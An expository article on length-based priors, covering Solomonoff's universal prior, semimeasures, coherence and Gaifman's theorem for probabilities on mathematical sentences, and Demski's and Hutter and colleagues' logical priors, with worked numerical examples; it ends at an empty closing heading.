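# Length-based priors over mathematical and self-referential hypotheses

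## What is a length-based prior, and what do the probability axioms require?

A length-based prior assigns starting probabilities to hypotheses according to their length. Each hypothesis gets a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its length, where length is the number of binary digits (bits) needed to write it down, so each extra bit halves the weight. The best-known example is the prior over computer programs that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences of bits. The same method can be applied to mathematical statements and to statements about probabilities, including the probabilities that the prior itself assigns. Unlike programs, statements can imply or rule out one another, and an assignment that ignores these relations breaks the axioms of probability.

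Length-based priors address the old problem of assigning starting probabilities to infinitely many hypotheses. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data, and rescales. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, remark that the multiplication is often straightforward and that the prior is the conceptually hard part. Six hypotheses can each start at 1/6, but equal probabilities don't work for infinitely many. Any fixed positive probability adds up to more than 1 after finitely many hypotheses, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. So the probabilities have to fall off along some ordering of the hypotheses.

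Many Bayesians do not say how hypotheses should be ordered. They hold that rationality requires degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms but leaves the choice of prior open, a view that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. A length-based prior is an attempt to narrow that choice. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi present it as a combination of two maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data, which rules out prior probabilities of zero, and Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. Their example is a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other particular string of that length, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a simple mechanism. The program "print 1 forever" is short, whereas a program for a typical 100-bit string more or less has to contain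 the whole string.

### Codes and the Kraft inequality

There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. If each has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights at any single length sum to 1, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. The usual solution is to restrict which strings count as descriptions. A set of strings is *prefix-free* if no member is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, but 01 could not be added because it begins with 0. A machine that reads a prefix-free code bit by bit needs no end marker, because a complete codeword never continues into a longer one.

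For any prefix-free set, the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all its members, where n is the length of each member, is at most 1. This is the *Kraft inequality*. To prove it, suppose a fair coin is tossed forever. The chance that the tosses begin with a given codeword of length n is 2⁻ⁿ. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. (For the four strings above, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.) The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explain the converse, that for any list of lengths satisfying the inequality, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists. The construction takes the lengths from shortest to longest and assigns each length n the next interval of size 2⁻ⁿ, starting from the left end of the unit interval.

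Making a code prefix-free requires only slightly longer codewords. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) give a crude method that works for every binary string: write as many 0s as the string has bits, then a 1, then the string, so that 101 becomes 0001101. This roughly doubles the length. The standard code in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* is more compact. It encodes the length first and uses about n + 2 log n + 1 bits for a string of n bits (with logarithms to base 2). The weight of the string is then about 2⁻ⁿ divided by 2n², and the total over all strings is finite.

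Suppose that every binary string is a hypothesis, and that the strings of length n have total weight t(n), so that their average weight is t(n) × 2⁻ⁿ. The totals t(n) must sum to at most 1, so they shrink towards zero, and the average must fall somewhat faster than 2⁻ⁿ. An extra factor of about 1/n² is enough, so 2⁻ⁿ is close to the slowest decay possible. Giving every string a weight of 1/n² would make the sum infinite, because there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. The limit applies only to averages, so one extremely long hypothesis can still have weight 1/2. The limit also depends on having so many hypotheses. If there were only three, each could have weight 1/3.

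### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's construction, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it, uses a *monotone machine*. Such a machine reads its program from a one-way tape, bit by bit, and writes output bits that it can never erase. Some monotone machines are *universal*: given a suitable code as the first part of the program, they imitate any other monotone machine. Fix one of these and call it U. For a finite binary string x, the universal prior is

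M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that U has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. No minimal program for x is a prefix of another, so the sum is at most 1 by the Kraft inequality. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) describes the likely strings as "those with many short explanations". Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the output of U begins with x when coin tosses determine the bits on the program tape.

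M covers random hypotheses as well as deterministic ones, even though each program has a definite output, as Troiani and Murfet explain. Some programs compute a fixed sequence, while others, called *samplers*, read their own code and then use the bits that follow as random numbers. A sampler can represent a biased coin or a whole statistical model with unknown parameters. For every computable Bayesian model that meets some regularity conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct one fixed machine that approximates it at every sample size. The machine's output probabilities match the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over its parameters, to within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2.

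M is called "universal" because it *dominates* every computable distribution. Let T be any monotone machine, let P(x) be the probability that T's output begins with x on random input, and let c be the length of the code that makes U imitate T. The coin tosses begin with that code with probability 2^(−c), and U then behaves exactly like T, so M(x) is at least 2^(−c) times P(x) for every string x. Each computable distribution comes from some monotone machine, so a bound of this form holds for all of them.

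Dominance requires more than giving every string a positive probability. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with two machines, one that copies its input to its output and one that ignores its input and prints only zeros. On random input, the copying machine can print any string, but it prints n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the other machine does so with probability 1. Since 2⁻ⁿ falls below any positive constant as n grows, the copying machine's distribution does not dominate the other.

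Dominance limits prediction error. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality shows that M's total logarithmic loss exceeds T's by at most c bits on any sequence, however long. Hutter and colleagues also state Solomonoff's theorem, which applies when the data come from a computable distribution μ. It bounds the squared difference between M's probability for the next bit and the true one, averaged over the possible data and summed over all time. This total is at most K(μ) · (ln 2)/2, where K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If that program is a thousand bits long, the total is no more than about 347.

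All of this depends on U. A different universal machine gives a different M, but each machine can simulate the other, so the two priors stay within constant factors of each other. How reassuring this is remains disputed. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If two machines are fixed and the sequence grows, the difference in description length per bit goes to zero. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the ratio of the two probabilities can be anything, because a machine can be designed to output any chosen string from a one-bit program. Constants that don't matter in a limit theorem can therefore determine every prediction anyone actually makes.

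We also cannot compute M exactly, but we can approximate it from below. We run the first s programs for s steps each, add up the weights of the minimal programs that have printed x so far, and then repeat with a larger s. The estimates never decrease, and they converge to M(x). But a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print x on the next one, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it will, so we never know how far an estimate is below M(x).

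### The missing probability

In a probability distribution over growing binary sequences, the probability of each string x equals the probability of x0 plus the probability of x1. M is only a *semimeasure*, because the probabilities it assigns to x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability it assigns to x. A machine with four programs is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose program 0 prints zeros forever, program 10 prints ones forever, program 110 prints 0101… forever, and program 111 prints a single 0 and then keeps running without printing anything else. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Every program except 10 begins its output with 0, so the string 0 has weight 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. Its continuations 00 and 01 have weights 1/2 and 1/8, which add up to only 5/8 because program 111, with weight 1/8, prints nothing after its first 0.

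Solomonoff's remedy was *normalisation*, which goes through the strings in order of length and rescales the weights of each string's two continuations so that they add up to the weight of the string itself. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes an alternative, the "measure mixture", which removes the programs that do not produce infinite output and then rescales once so that the total is 1. The two remedies give different results on the toy machine.

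| Output begins with | Raw weight | Solomonoff's normalisation | Silent program removed, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| 00 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 4/7 |
| 01 | 1/8 | 3/20 | 1/7 |

Once a 0 has appeared, both repaired versions give probability 4/5 to a second 0. They give different probabilities for the first bit because Solomonoff's method counts the silent program for as long as it is still producing output.

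No algorithm identifies the silent programs, so nobody can simply remove them from the real M. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that normalisation keeps dominance, because the normalised value is never below M. But normalisation loses approximation from below. When a slow program finally prints x1, the share of x0 falls, so estimates of a normalised probability can go down as well as up. They still converge, but a later estimate is no longer guaranteed to be better.

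It is less clear what the missing mass means. One common reading is that it is the probability that the sequence ends. In work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent that uses a prior of this kind, this is interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read the missing mass as total ignorance. On their reading, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much weight as the semimeasure does. In the toy example, after a first 0, the raw weights support a probability of at least 2/3 for another 0 and at least 1/6 for a 1. The remaining 1/6 can be divided between them in any way, so the probability of a second 0 is between 2/3 and 5/6. They also study a cautious rule that values each option by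 the worst distribution in the set, and find that this makes some expected values easier to approximate. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

Sterkenburg objects to the literal reading in particular. The framework rests on the assumption that one can encode any prediction problem as a sequence of bits. If so, the bits should also be able to encode the end of the world, and there is no need to represent it by letting the probabilities sum to less than one. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity, because they let the class of approximable hypotheses contain a dominating member. That seems the safest view of M, and the ignorance reading is compatible with it.

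### From strings to sentences

Programs are compared only by the data they print, but mathematical statements are logically related before any data arrive. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) ask what probabilities other statements should have if some statements have given probabilities of being true. Weighting by length alone gives a bad answer. It assigns "not not A" less weight than "A" because it is longer, though the two are equivalent. The probabilities of "A" and "not A" should also sum to 1, but their raw weights almost never do.

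Stating the requirement exactly takes some terms from logic. A *formula* is a well-formed expression in a formal language. The language of arithmetic, for example, has symbols for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and equality, as well as logical symbols such as "and", "not" and "for all". "x equals y + y for some y" is a formula, but it is neither true nor false until x has a value, so x is called a free variable. A *sentence* is a formula with no free variables, such as "every x equals y + y for some y", which is false for the natural numbers. A *theory* is a set of sentences, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A sentence is *provable* in a theory, and is called a *theorem* of it, if a finite series of steps ends in that sentence and each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. A theory is *consistent* if it proves no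 contradiction.

A *complete theory* is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. The set of all true sentences about the natural numbers is one example. Peano arithmetic is not a complete theory. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that it leaves some sentences undecided if it is consistent, so many different complete theories contain its axioms.

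Now let P assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence, against the background of some consistent theory. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three conditions under which P is *coherent*:

- P(A) = 1 whenever A is a logical truth.
- If A and B are provably equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
- For all A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The familiar rules of probability follow from these conditions. Every theorem is equivalent to a logical truth, so it has probability 1. Substituting a logical truth for A in the last condition gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1, so contradictions have probability 0. If A and B exclude each other, splitting "A or B" by whether A holds gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). If A implies B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so P(A) cannot exceed P(B).

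The traditional defence of these conditions is a betting argument that goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "not A" will regard 1.10 as a fair price for a pair of tickets that pays exactly 1 whatever happens. But the conditions are very demanding in mathematics. Yuan's example is the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each possible value a probability of about a tenth, but one value is provably correct, so a coherent assignment must give it probability 1 from the start. Coherence amounts to knowing every theorem in advance, and no computable assignment that is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic can be coherent.

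### Gaifman's representation theorem

The logician Haim Gaifman, who developed a theory of probabilities on sentences in the 1960s, is usually cited for the result that a coherent assignment is the same thing as a probability measure over complete theories. This is far easier to work with than a separate constraint for each pair of sentences. For each coherent P, there is exactly one measure over the complete theories compatible with the axioms such that P(A) is the total weight of the theories that contain A, and every such measure yields a coherent P. Yuan states the theorem for models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. The two versions agree because every sentence is either true or false in a given model, so each model determines one complete theory.

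For example, a language with only two independent basic statements, A and B, has four complete theories. If "A and B" has weight 1/2, "A and not B" 1/4, "B and not A" 1/8, and "neither" 1/8, then P(A) = 3/4, P(B) = 5/8 and P(A or B) = 7/8. The probabilities are coherent because every one is a sum over the same four weights.

Going from a measure to an assignment is just as easy in the general case. P(A) is defined as the chance that a complete theory drawn at random from the measure contains A. If the theory contains A, it contains exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B"; otherwise it contains neither. This gives the third condition.

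The other direction uses the strings of the earlier sections. If we list all the sentences in some order, a complete theory becomes an infinite binary sequence, with a 1 in the nth place if the theory contains the nth sentence and a 0 if it contains the negation. A finite string such as 101 corresponds to the sentence "the first holds, the second does not, and the third does". We give the string the probability that P gives to that sentence. By the third coherence condition, the weight of each string equals the combined weight of its two continuations, which is the equation that M violates. By a standard theorem of measure theory, such weights extend to a unique probability measure on infinite sequences. Some sequences are inconsistent, but any inconsistency already appears in a finite initial string, where P is 0. There are only countably many finite strings, so the inconsistent sequences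 have total weight zero.

A reasoner updates on a sentence B by deleting the complete theories that lack B and rescaling the probability that remains, so the new probability of A is P(A and B) divided by P(B). In Yuan's example, a reasoner who is certain of Peano arithmetic comes to accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so deletes the theories that deny it.

The theorem also raises a problem for length-based priors. Peano arithmetic has uncountably many complete extensions, but there are only countably many finite descriptions, so most of these extensions have no finite description and therefore no length. A prior can use length only by measuring finite pieces of a theory, such as the sentences it contains.

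### Numbering and self-reference

Sentences of arithmetic can also refer to sentences, through Gödel numbering. This assigns each symbol of the language a fixed block of bits. A sentence's number, written in binary, is a 1 followed by the blocks for its symbols in order, so every sentence has its own number. Operations on sentences, such as negating one or checking a proof line by line, become computable operations on numbers. Peano arithmetic can express any such operation and verify each particular calculation. The length of a sentence is a simple function of its number, so arithmetic can also express length-based weights.

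Let F(x) be any formula with one free variable, that is, any property of numbers that the language can express. The *diagonal lemma* provides a sentence G such that the theory proves that G holds if and only if F holds of the number of G. G is, in effect, the statement that G itself has property F.

The proof uses substitution. Given the number n of a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be the number of the sentence that results when the numeral for n replaces that variable. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let k be the number of the formula "F holds of d(x)". Replacing x with the numeral for k gives the sentence "F holds of d(k)", which we call G. By definition, d(k) is the number of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for k into formula number k, and that sentence is G. So G is provably equivalent to the claim that F holds of G's own number.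 The construction is not circular, because G refers only to the number k and a recipe for computing with it.

If the property is "no proof of sentence number x exists", the lemma yields the sentence Gödel used to show that arithmetic is incomplete. If the language also has a symbol for probability, the property can be "the probability of sentence number x is below r". G is then a liar-type sentence, provably equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below r.

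## How can mathematical theories be weighted by length without breaking the axioms?

No rule that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by length alone can be coherent. "A or not A" and "A and not A" differ in a single connective and have the same length, but the first must have probability 1 and the second 0. This rules out the most direct way to carry Solomonoff's idea over to mathematics, which would be to give every sentence of length n a probability of 2^(-n).

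The rule fails on ordinary sentences too. If each symbol takes 4 bits, a ten-symbol sentence and its negation have weights 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁴, which add up to about 10⁻¹² instead of 1. Multiplying every weight by a constant could make this pair add up to 1, but longer pairs would still add up to less. Equivalent sentences should also have equal weights, but the weights of "A and A", "A and A and A" and so on, which are all equivalent to A, shrink towards zero. The only weight they could share is therefore zero, even if A is a theorem. And "A or B" gets less weight than A because it is longer, though it should get at least as much because A implies it.

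In the LessWrong post *Thought experiments on simplicity in logical probability*, Manfred (2014) traces the problem to negation. Every complicated sentence has a negation that is about as complicated, so a prior cannot make all complicated sentences improbable. A reasoner who knows nothing that separates A from "not A" should give each of them probability 1/2, however long they are. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, adds that a conjunction of many parts should have a low probability and a disjunction of many parts a high one. For example, if ten independent statements each have probability 1/2, joining them with "and" gives a sentence with probability 1/1024, while joining them with "or" gives a sentence of the same length with probability 1023/1024.

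Simplicity can still affect probabilities when something breaks the symmetry. Suppose a trusted source says that a complicated sum equals exactly one of three expressions of differing complexity. Giving the simplest expression the highest probability violates no axiom. Manfred asks whether such a preference would be justified, using the digits of π as an example. If the preference fell exponentially with complexity, a block of a hundred zeros would be enormously more likely than an irregular one. Another commenter, lackofcheese, proposed checking where simple strings such as 0123456789 first occur in π and comparing them with random strings of the same length. If simplicity mattered, the simple strings should tend to occur earlier. Most mathematicians expect all strings of a given length to be equally frequent in π in the long run. This doesn't support the preference, but it leaves open whether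 simple strings are more common among the early digits.

### Updating M on truth values

Another approach keeps the universal prior M but lets the nth bit stand for the nth sentence, as in the proof of Gaifman's theorem. It then updates M on the bits for the sentences already accepted. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) finds two faults in this scheme.

After an update on A, M still assigns some probability to a 1 in the place for "not A", because nothing in M represents the logical relation between the two sentences. The second fault is that M's programs must print their bits in sequence, which a program that searches for proofs cannot do. It can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic in the order in which it finds proofs, but if the fifth sentence is undecidable, it will search forever at the fifth bit and never print the sixth.

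Guessing the undecidable bits doesn't help. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) cites a theorem of Jockusch and Soare that the set of complete theories extending Peano arithmetic is *negligible*, meaning that a machine supplied with random bits has probability zero of printing one of them. M is the output distribution of such a machine, so it gives weight zero to the whole set of theories that a coherent prior should distribute its probability over. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) argued that M would at least learn the rules of logic from the bits, as it learns other patterns, but withdrew the argument after Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments.

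To deal with the problem of order, Demski lets programs print pairs, each consisting of a location and a bit, in any order. The pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1. A program may later print (40, 0), so the definition has to settle what happens in a conflict, and he gives three versions:

- M′1 uses the first pair printed for each location, so bit 40 stays at 1.
- M′2 removes a program from the mixture entirely once it prints conflicting pairs.
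- M′3 uses the last pair printed, so bit 40 becomes 0. A program that keeps changing a bit forever contributes nothing for that location.

M′1 dominates M, and each later prior dominates the one before it. M′1 can imitate M by printing the locations in order. M′2 can imitate M′1 because a program can check its own output and suppress any second pair for a location. M′3 can imitate M′2 because a program that should drop out can print conflicting pairs for every location forever. Demski conjectures that none of these relations holds in reverse.

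The extra freedom can make a prior impossible to approximate. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* studies machines that may edit their earlier output and proves that no approximable measure is universal, and Demski cites related work to conclude that M′3 cannot be approximated. All three versions solve the problem of order, since they allow a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic as it finds them. But they do not enforce logical consistency, so a program can still mark both A and "not A" as true. The two sentences occupy different locations, so the pairs do not conflict.

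### Drawing a theory at random

Demski (2009) had earlier tried weighting sets of axioms by length and deleting the inconsistent ones, in a mailing-list message titled *prior over assertions*. He compared a set of axioms to a machine with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its output when a contradiction appears. Each set can add its weight to a conclusion once and withdraw it once, so the totals eventually converge. But a finite set of axioms usually leaves many sentences undecided, and for those the probabilities of A and "not A" add to less than 1. Demski did not then know how to make the prior obey the probability axioms.

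One way to decide every sentence is to go through them from shortest to longest. If a sentence and its negation are both consistent with the choices made so far, a fair coin toss decides between them; otherwise the procedure chooses the consistent one. The result is a random complete theory, so the probabilities are coherent by Gaifman's theorem. This is a special case of a tree construction in which Hutter and colleagues split the probability between each sentence and its negation in turn. The weakness is that long sentences come late, and the procedure guarantees the nth sentence a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ if it is consistent. About a million binary strings are shorter than 20 bits, so the guarantee for a 20-bit sentence may be as weak as about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

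Demski's 2012 construction also decides every sentence, but it takes them in a random order that favours short ones:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a grammar that makes longer sentences less likely.
2. If the sentence contradicts itself or the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever, using the same grammar each time.

The prior probability of A is the probability that the process eventually keeps A.

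The grammar builds a sentence by choosing each piece of syntax at random. It might write the numerical subscripts of predicates, functions and variables by repeatedly choosing among the ten digits and stopping, each with probability 1/11. The subscript 7 then has probability 1/121 and the subscript 42 has probability 1/1331. Every further symbol multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, so the weight of a sentence falls roughly exponentially with its length. The details can vary. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop note, restates the process with weights proportional to 2 to the power of minus the length. This version also skips sentences that already follow from those kept, which reduces the number of draws without changing any probabilities.

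The process never stops, but with probability 1 it settles any given sentence after finitely many draws. One can include a background theory by starting with its axioms among the kept sentences.

Hahn argues that a good prior should, among other things, give a sentence of length n a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ unless coherence forces it to be 0. Demski's process meets this bound because any consistent sentence can be drawn first. With weights of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of drawing a particular sentence first is at least 2⁻ⁿ (more if the weights sum to less than 1 and are rescaled), and later draws can only add to the sentence's probability. A consistent 20-bit sentence therefore gets a probability of at least about one in a million, whereas the shortest-first procedure guarantees it almost no probability.

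### Why the result is coherent

Demski adapts four rules for probabilities on sentences from the philosopher Brian Weatherson:

- P0: P(A) = 0 if the negation of A is provable.
- P1: P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
- P2: if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B).
- P3: P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

These rules give coherence in the sense defined earlier. P1 gives logical truths probability 1. Equivalent sentences imply each other, so applying P2 in both directions makes their probabilities equal. The last condition follows from applying P3 to "A and B" and "A and not B". Their disjunction is equivalent to A, and their conjunction is a contradiction with probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

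The proof that the process obeys the rules depends on the fact that repeated draws will, with probability 1, eventually produce any given sentence. Let g be the chance that the grammar produces a particular sentence S on any one draw. The grammar can produce every sentence, so g is positive. The chance that S fails to appear in n draws is (1 − g)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So if S never conflicts with the kept sentences, the process will eventually keep it, with probability 1.

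P0 holds because the process discards every contradictory sentence. P1 holds because a provable sentence never conflicts with a consistent set, so the process eventually keeps it. For P2, suppose A implies B and the process has kept A. Any sentence that would rule out B would also contradict A, so the process discards it. B therefore stays consistent with the kept sentences, and the process eventually keeps B too. Every theory that contains A then also contains B, except in cases with total probability zero, so B is at least as probable as A.

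To prove P3, we first note that if the process keeps "A or B", it cannot keep both "not A" and "not B". One of A and B therefore remains consistent with everything kept, and the process eventually keeps it. Conversely, by the argument for P2, a theory that contains A or contains B also contains "A or B". So P(A or B) is the probability that at least one of the two sentences appears. Similarly, "A and B" appears exactly when A and B both do. P3 is then the ordinary counting rule for two events, since adding the chance of A to the chance of B counts the cases with both twice.

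The same reasoning shows that the finished set is a complete theory. If a sentence S stays consistent with the kept sentences, the process keeps S; otherwise, the kept sentences imply "not S", and the process keeps that. The process therefore draws a complete theory at random, so Gaifman's theorem gives another proof that the probabilities are coherent.

### A worked example

For example, a grammar over two basic statements, a and b, might produce only five sentences: a with probability 0.4, "not a" with 0.2, b with 0.2, "not b" with 0.1 and "not (a and b)" with 0.1. This grammar cannot produce every consequence of the kept sentences, so P(a) here means the probability that the finished theory implies a.

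Other sentences can be drawn first and affect whether a wins, so P(a) need not equal 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667, the value given by the first two weights alone. Each of the five sentences is consistent on its own, so the process always keeps the first one drawn, and we can work out P(a) separately for each possible first draw.

| First sentence kept | Chance | P(a) afterwards | Contribution to P(a) |
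|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 1 | 0.400 |
| not a | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 4/7 | 0.114 |
| not b | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.067 |
| not (a and b) | 0.1 | 14/27 | 0.052 |

If b comes first, a is accepted only if it comes before both "not a" and "not (a and b)", since either would rule it out once b holds. The weight of a is 0.4 and the combined weight of the other two is 0.3, so the probability of a is 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. If "not b" comes first, "not (a and b)" already follows, so only "not a" can rule out a, and the probability of a is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

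If "not (a and b)" comes first, any of the other four sentences changes the theory, and their weights add up to 0.9. Drawing a makes a true in the theory, while drawing "not a" or b makes it false. Drawing "not b" leaves a undecided, with probability 2/3 as before. The probability of a in this case is therefore (0.4 + 0.1 × 2/3)/0.9 = 14/27. The contributions in the table add up to 598/945, or about 0.633.

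The same method gives P(b) ≈ 0.570, P(a and b) ≈ 0.314 and P(a or b) ≈ 0.889. P3 holds, since 0.633 + 0.570 and 0.889 + 0.314 both equal 1.203. "Not (a and b)" has probability 0.686, even though it shares the lowest weight in the grammar, because it is equivalent to "not a or not b" and can be true in several ways.

In this example, a is more probable than "not a" mainly because the grammar makes the negation less likely. This bias is an accident of notation, and a grammar that treats each sentence and its negation alike removes it. Hahn notes that under such a grammar, any atomic sentence that no axiom constrains has probability exactly 1/2. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Manfred's post, says that Demski takes this symmetric version more seriously.

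Garrabrant also says the prior assumes that the truth values of simple sentences tend to affect those of complicated sentences more than the reverse, not that simple sentences are more likely to be true. Simple sentences come early, when there are few constraints, so their probabilities stay closer to 1/2. In a long list of mutually exclusive sentences, the average probability is well below 1/2, so the simple ones look more likely than the rest. If exactly five sentences in a list of seven are true, the average is 5/7, so the simple ones look less likely than the rest. His account seems to describe the prior better than Occam's razor does, at least for the symmetric version.

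### The conjectured link to M′2

To compare his prior with priors over bit strings, Demski describes sequences in first-order logic. One symbol stands for the whole sequence, two function symbols stand for adding a 0 or a 1 to the front of a sequence, and another symbol stands for the part not yet seen. "The sequence begins with 0011" can then be written as a first-order sentence, and its prior probability can serve as the probability of the string 0011.

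He conjectures that the resulting prior is *exponentially equivalent* to M′2. A prior P exponentially dominates Q if there are positive constants α and β such that P(x) is greater than α × Q(x)^β for every x, and two priors are exponentially equivalent if each exponentially dominates the other. This is weaker than ordinary dominance, which requires β = 1. If P dominates Q, reaching any conclusion from P takes at most a fixed amount more evidence than reaching it from Q, whereas under exponential dominance it can take a fixed multiple of the evidence.

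The relation is weaker because translating programs into logic makes them longer. First-order logic can describe any computation, so for each program in M′2 there are axioms that imply the same pairs. But each bit of the program takes several bits to write in logical notation. If it takes three, a 100-bit program with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes a theory with weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. Setting β = 3 compensates for this loss at every program length, which no constant factor can do.

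In the other direction, Demski imagines a machine that reads random bits as sentences and prints every pair that follows from them. M′2 contains this machine with some fixed weight, and inconsistent theories drop out because they eventually imply conflicting pairs. The sketch has a gap, because an endless stream of random sentences will include a contradiction with probability 1. Demski's process skips the sentence that causes the contradiction, but M′2 removes the whole program. The imitating machine would therefore have to stop reading after finitely many sentences, and Demski doesn't work out how this would affect the result. He says the argument is too informal to be a proof and leaves the statement as a conjecture.

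### A mixture of interpretations

Hutter and colleagues build a coherent prior without any random process. They use *interpretations*, which specify what objects exist and what each symbol means, so that every sentence is true or false. Their main construction uses only *separating* interpretations, in which any two different functions differ at some argument that the language can name. An interpretation with extra, nameless numbers can fail this test, because a property might hold for 0, 1, 2 and every other named number but fail for a nameless one. Excluding such interpretations ensures that the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition.

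The construction lists all the sentences that are true in at least one separating interpretation. For the ith sentence, it selects one separating interpretation in which the sentence is true and gives that interpretation weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. P(A) is the total weight of the selected interpretations in which A is true. Sums over a fixed collection of interpretations are coherent, and the ith sentence has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

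We can introduce length into this definition by ordering the list from short sentences to long ones. A sentence of n bits then comes before place 2ⁿ⁺¹, so its weight is greater than 2⁻⁽²ⁿ⁺²⁾. For a 20-bit sentence, this guarantees only a weight above 2⁻⁴², well below the 2⁻²⁰ that the length bound requires. The definition works with any positive weights that add up to 1, so we can use weights proportional to 2⁻ⁿ instead and meet the bound for every sentence on the list. Hutter and colleagues also give a version without the separating restriction, which covers every sentence that is true in some interpretation but may lose the Gaifman condition.

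Demski's prior has a similar form. In the worked example, each possible first sentence contributed a probability assignment in which that sentence was certain, and P(a) was the weighted average of the five. To settle the remaining sentences, Demski's process continues to draw sentences at random, while Hutter and colleagues select a single interpretation, which settles them all at once.

The choice of interpretation can change the probabilities a great deal. If we apply the second method to the five sentences of the example, with the same weights, the sentence a contributes 0.4 to P(a) and "not a" contributes nothing. For each of the other three, we could select an interpretation in which a is true or one in which it is false. P(a) can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on choices that the theorem leaves open. This is adequate for the theorem's purpose of proving that a prior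 with the desired properties exists. Demski's process is more informative about what to believe about a particular sentence, because it determines every probability once the grammar is fixed. It is also easier to approximate. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes the prior of Hutter and colleagues as quite desirable but notes that it has no computable approximation.

### What the length measures

"Length" refers to something different in each of these constructions.

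| Prior | What has a length | What settles the remaining sentences |
|---|---|---|
| M and M′1 to M′3 | A program that lists truth values | The program's own output, with no logical check |
| Demski, 2009 | A set of axioms | Nothing, so some remain undecided |
| Demski, 2012 | Each sentence drawn, and through them a finite theory | Further random sentences |
| Hutter and colleagues, ordered by length | A sentence on the list | One selected interpretation |
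| Modified Demski prior | A program that lists a theory | Further random programs |

In Demski's 2012 prior, the chance that the first few draws produce a particular list of consistent sentences is at least the product of their weights, or about 2 to the power of minus their combined length. Short finite theories therefore get more probability than long ones. But by this measure, a theory with infinitely many axioms is infinitely long, even if the axioms follow a simple pattern. Peano arithmetic is such a theory because its induction principle has a separate axiom for each formula, although a short program can list all of these axioms.

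The modified Demski prior instead measures the length of the program that generates a theory. As *A problem with the modified Demski prior* defines it, the process feeds random bits to a universal machine and reads the output as a list of sentences, possibly infinite. It keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the axioms and the lists already kept, discards it otherwise, and then draws another. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the main advance is that this prior can give positive probability to certain infinite, computable lists of sentences, the standard example being Peano arithmetic. The advantage is smaller in a language with spare symbols, where a single long sentence about numbers and sets of numbers can imply every induction axiom. Measuring programs does not guarantee that the prior learns as Solomonoff's does, and *A problem with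 the modified Demski prior* argues that it can fail to learn even the bias of a coin.

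## Does such a prior learn from evidence?

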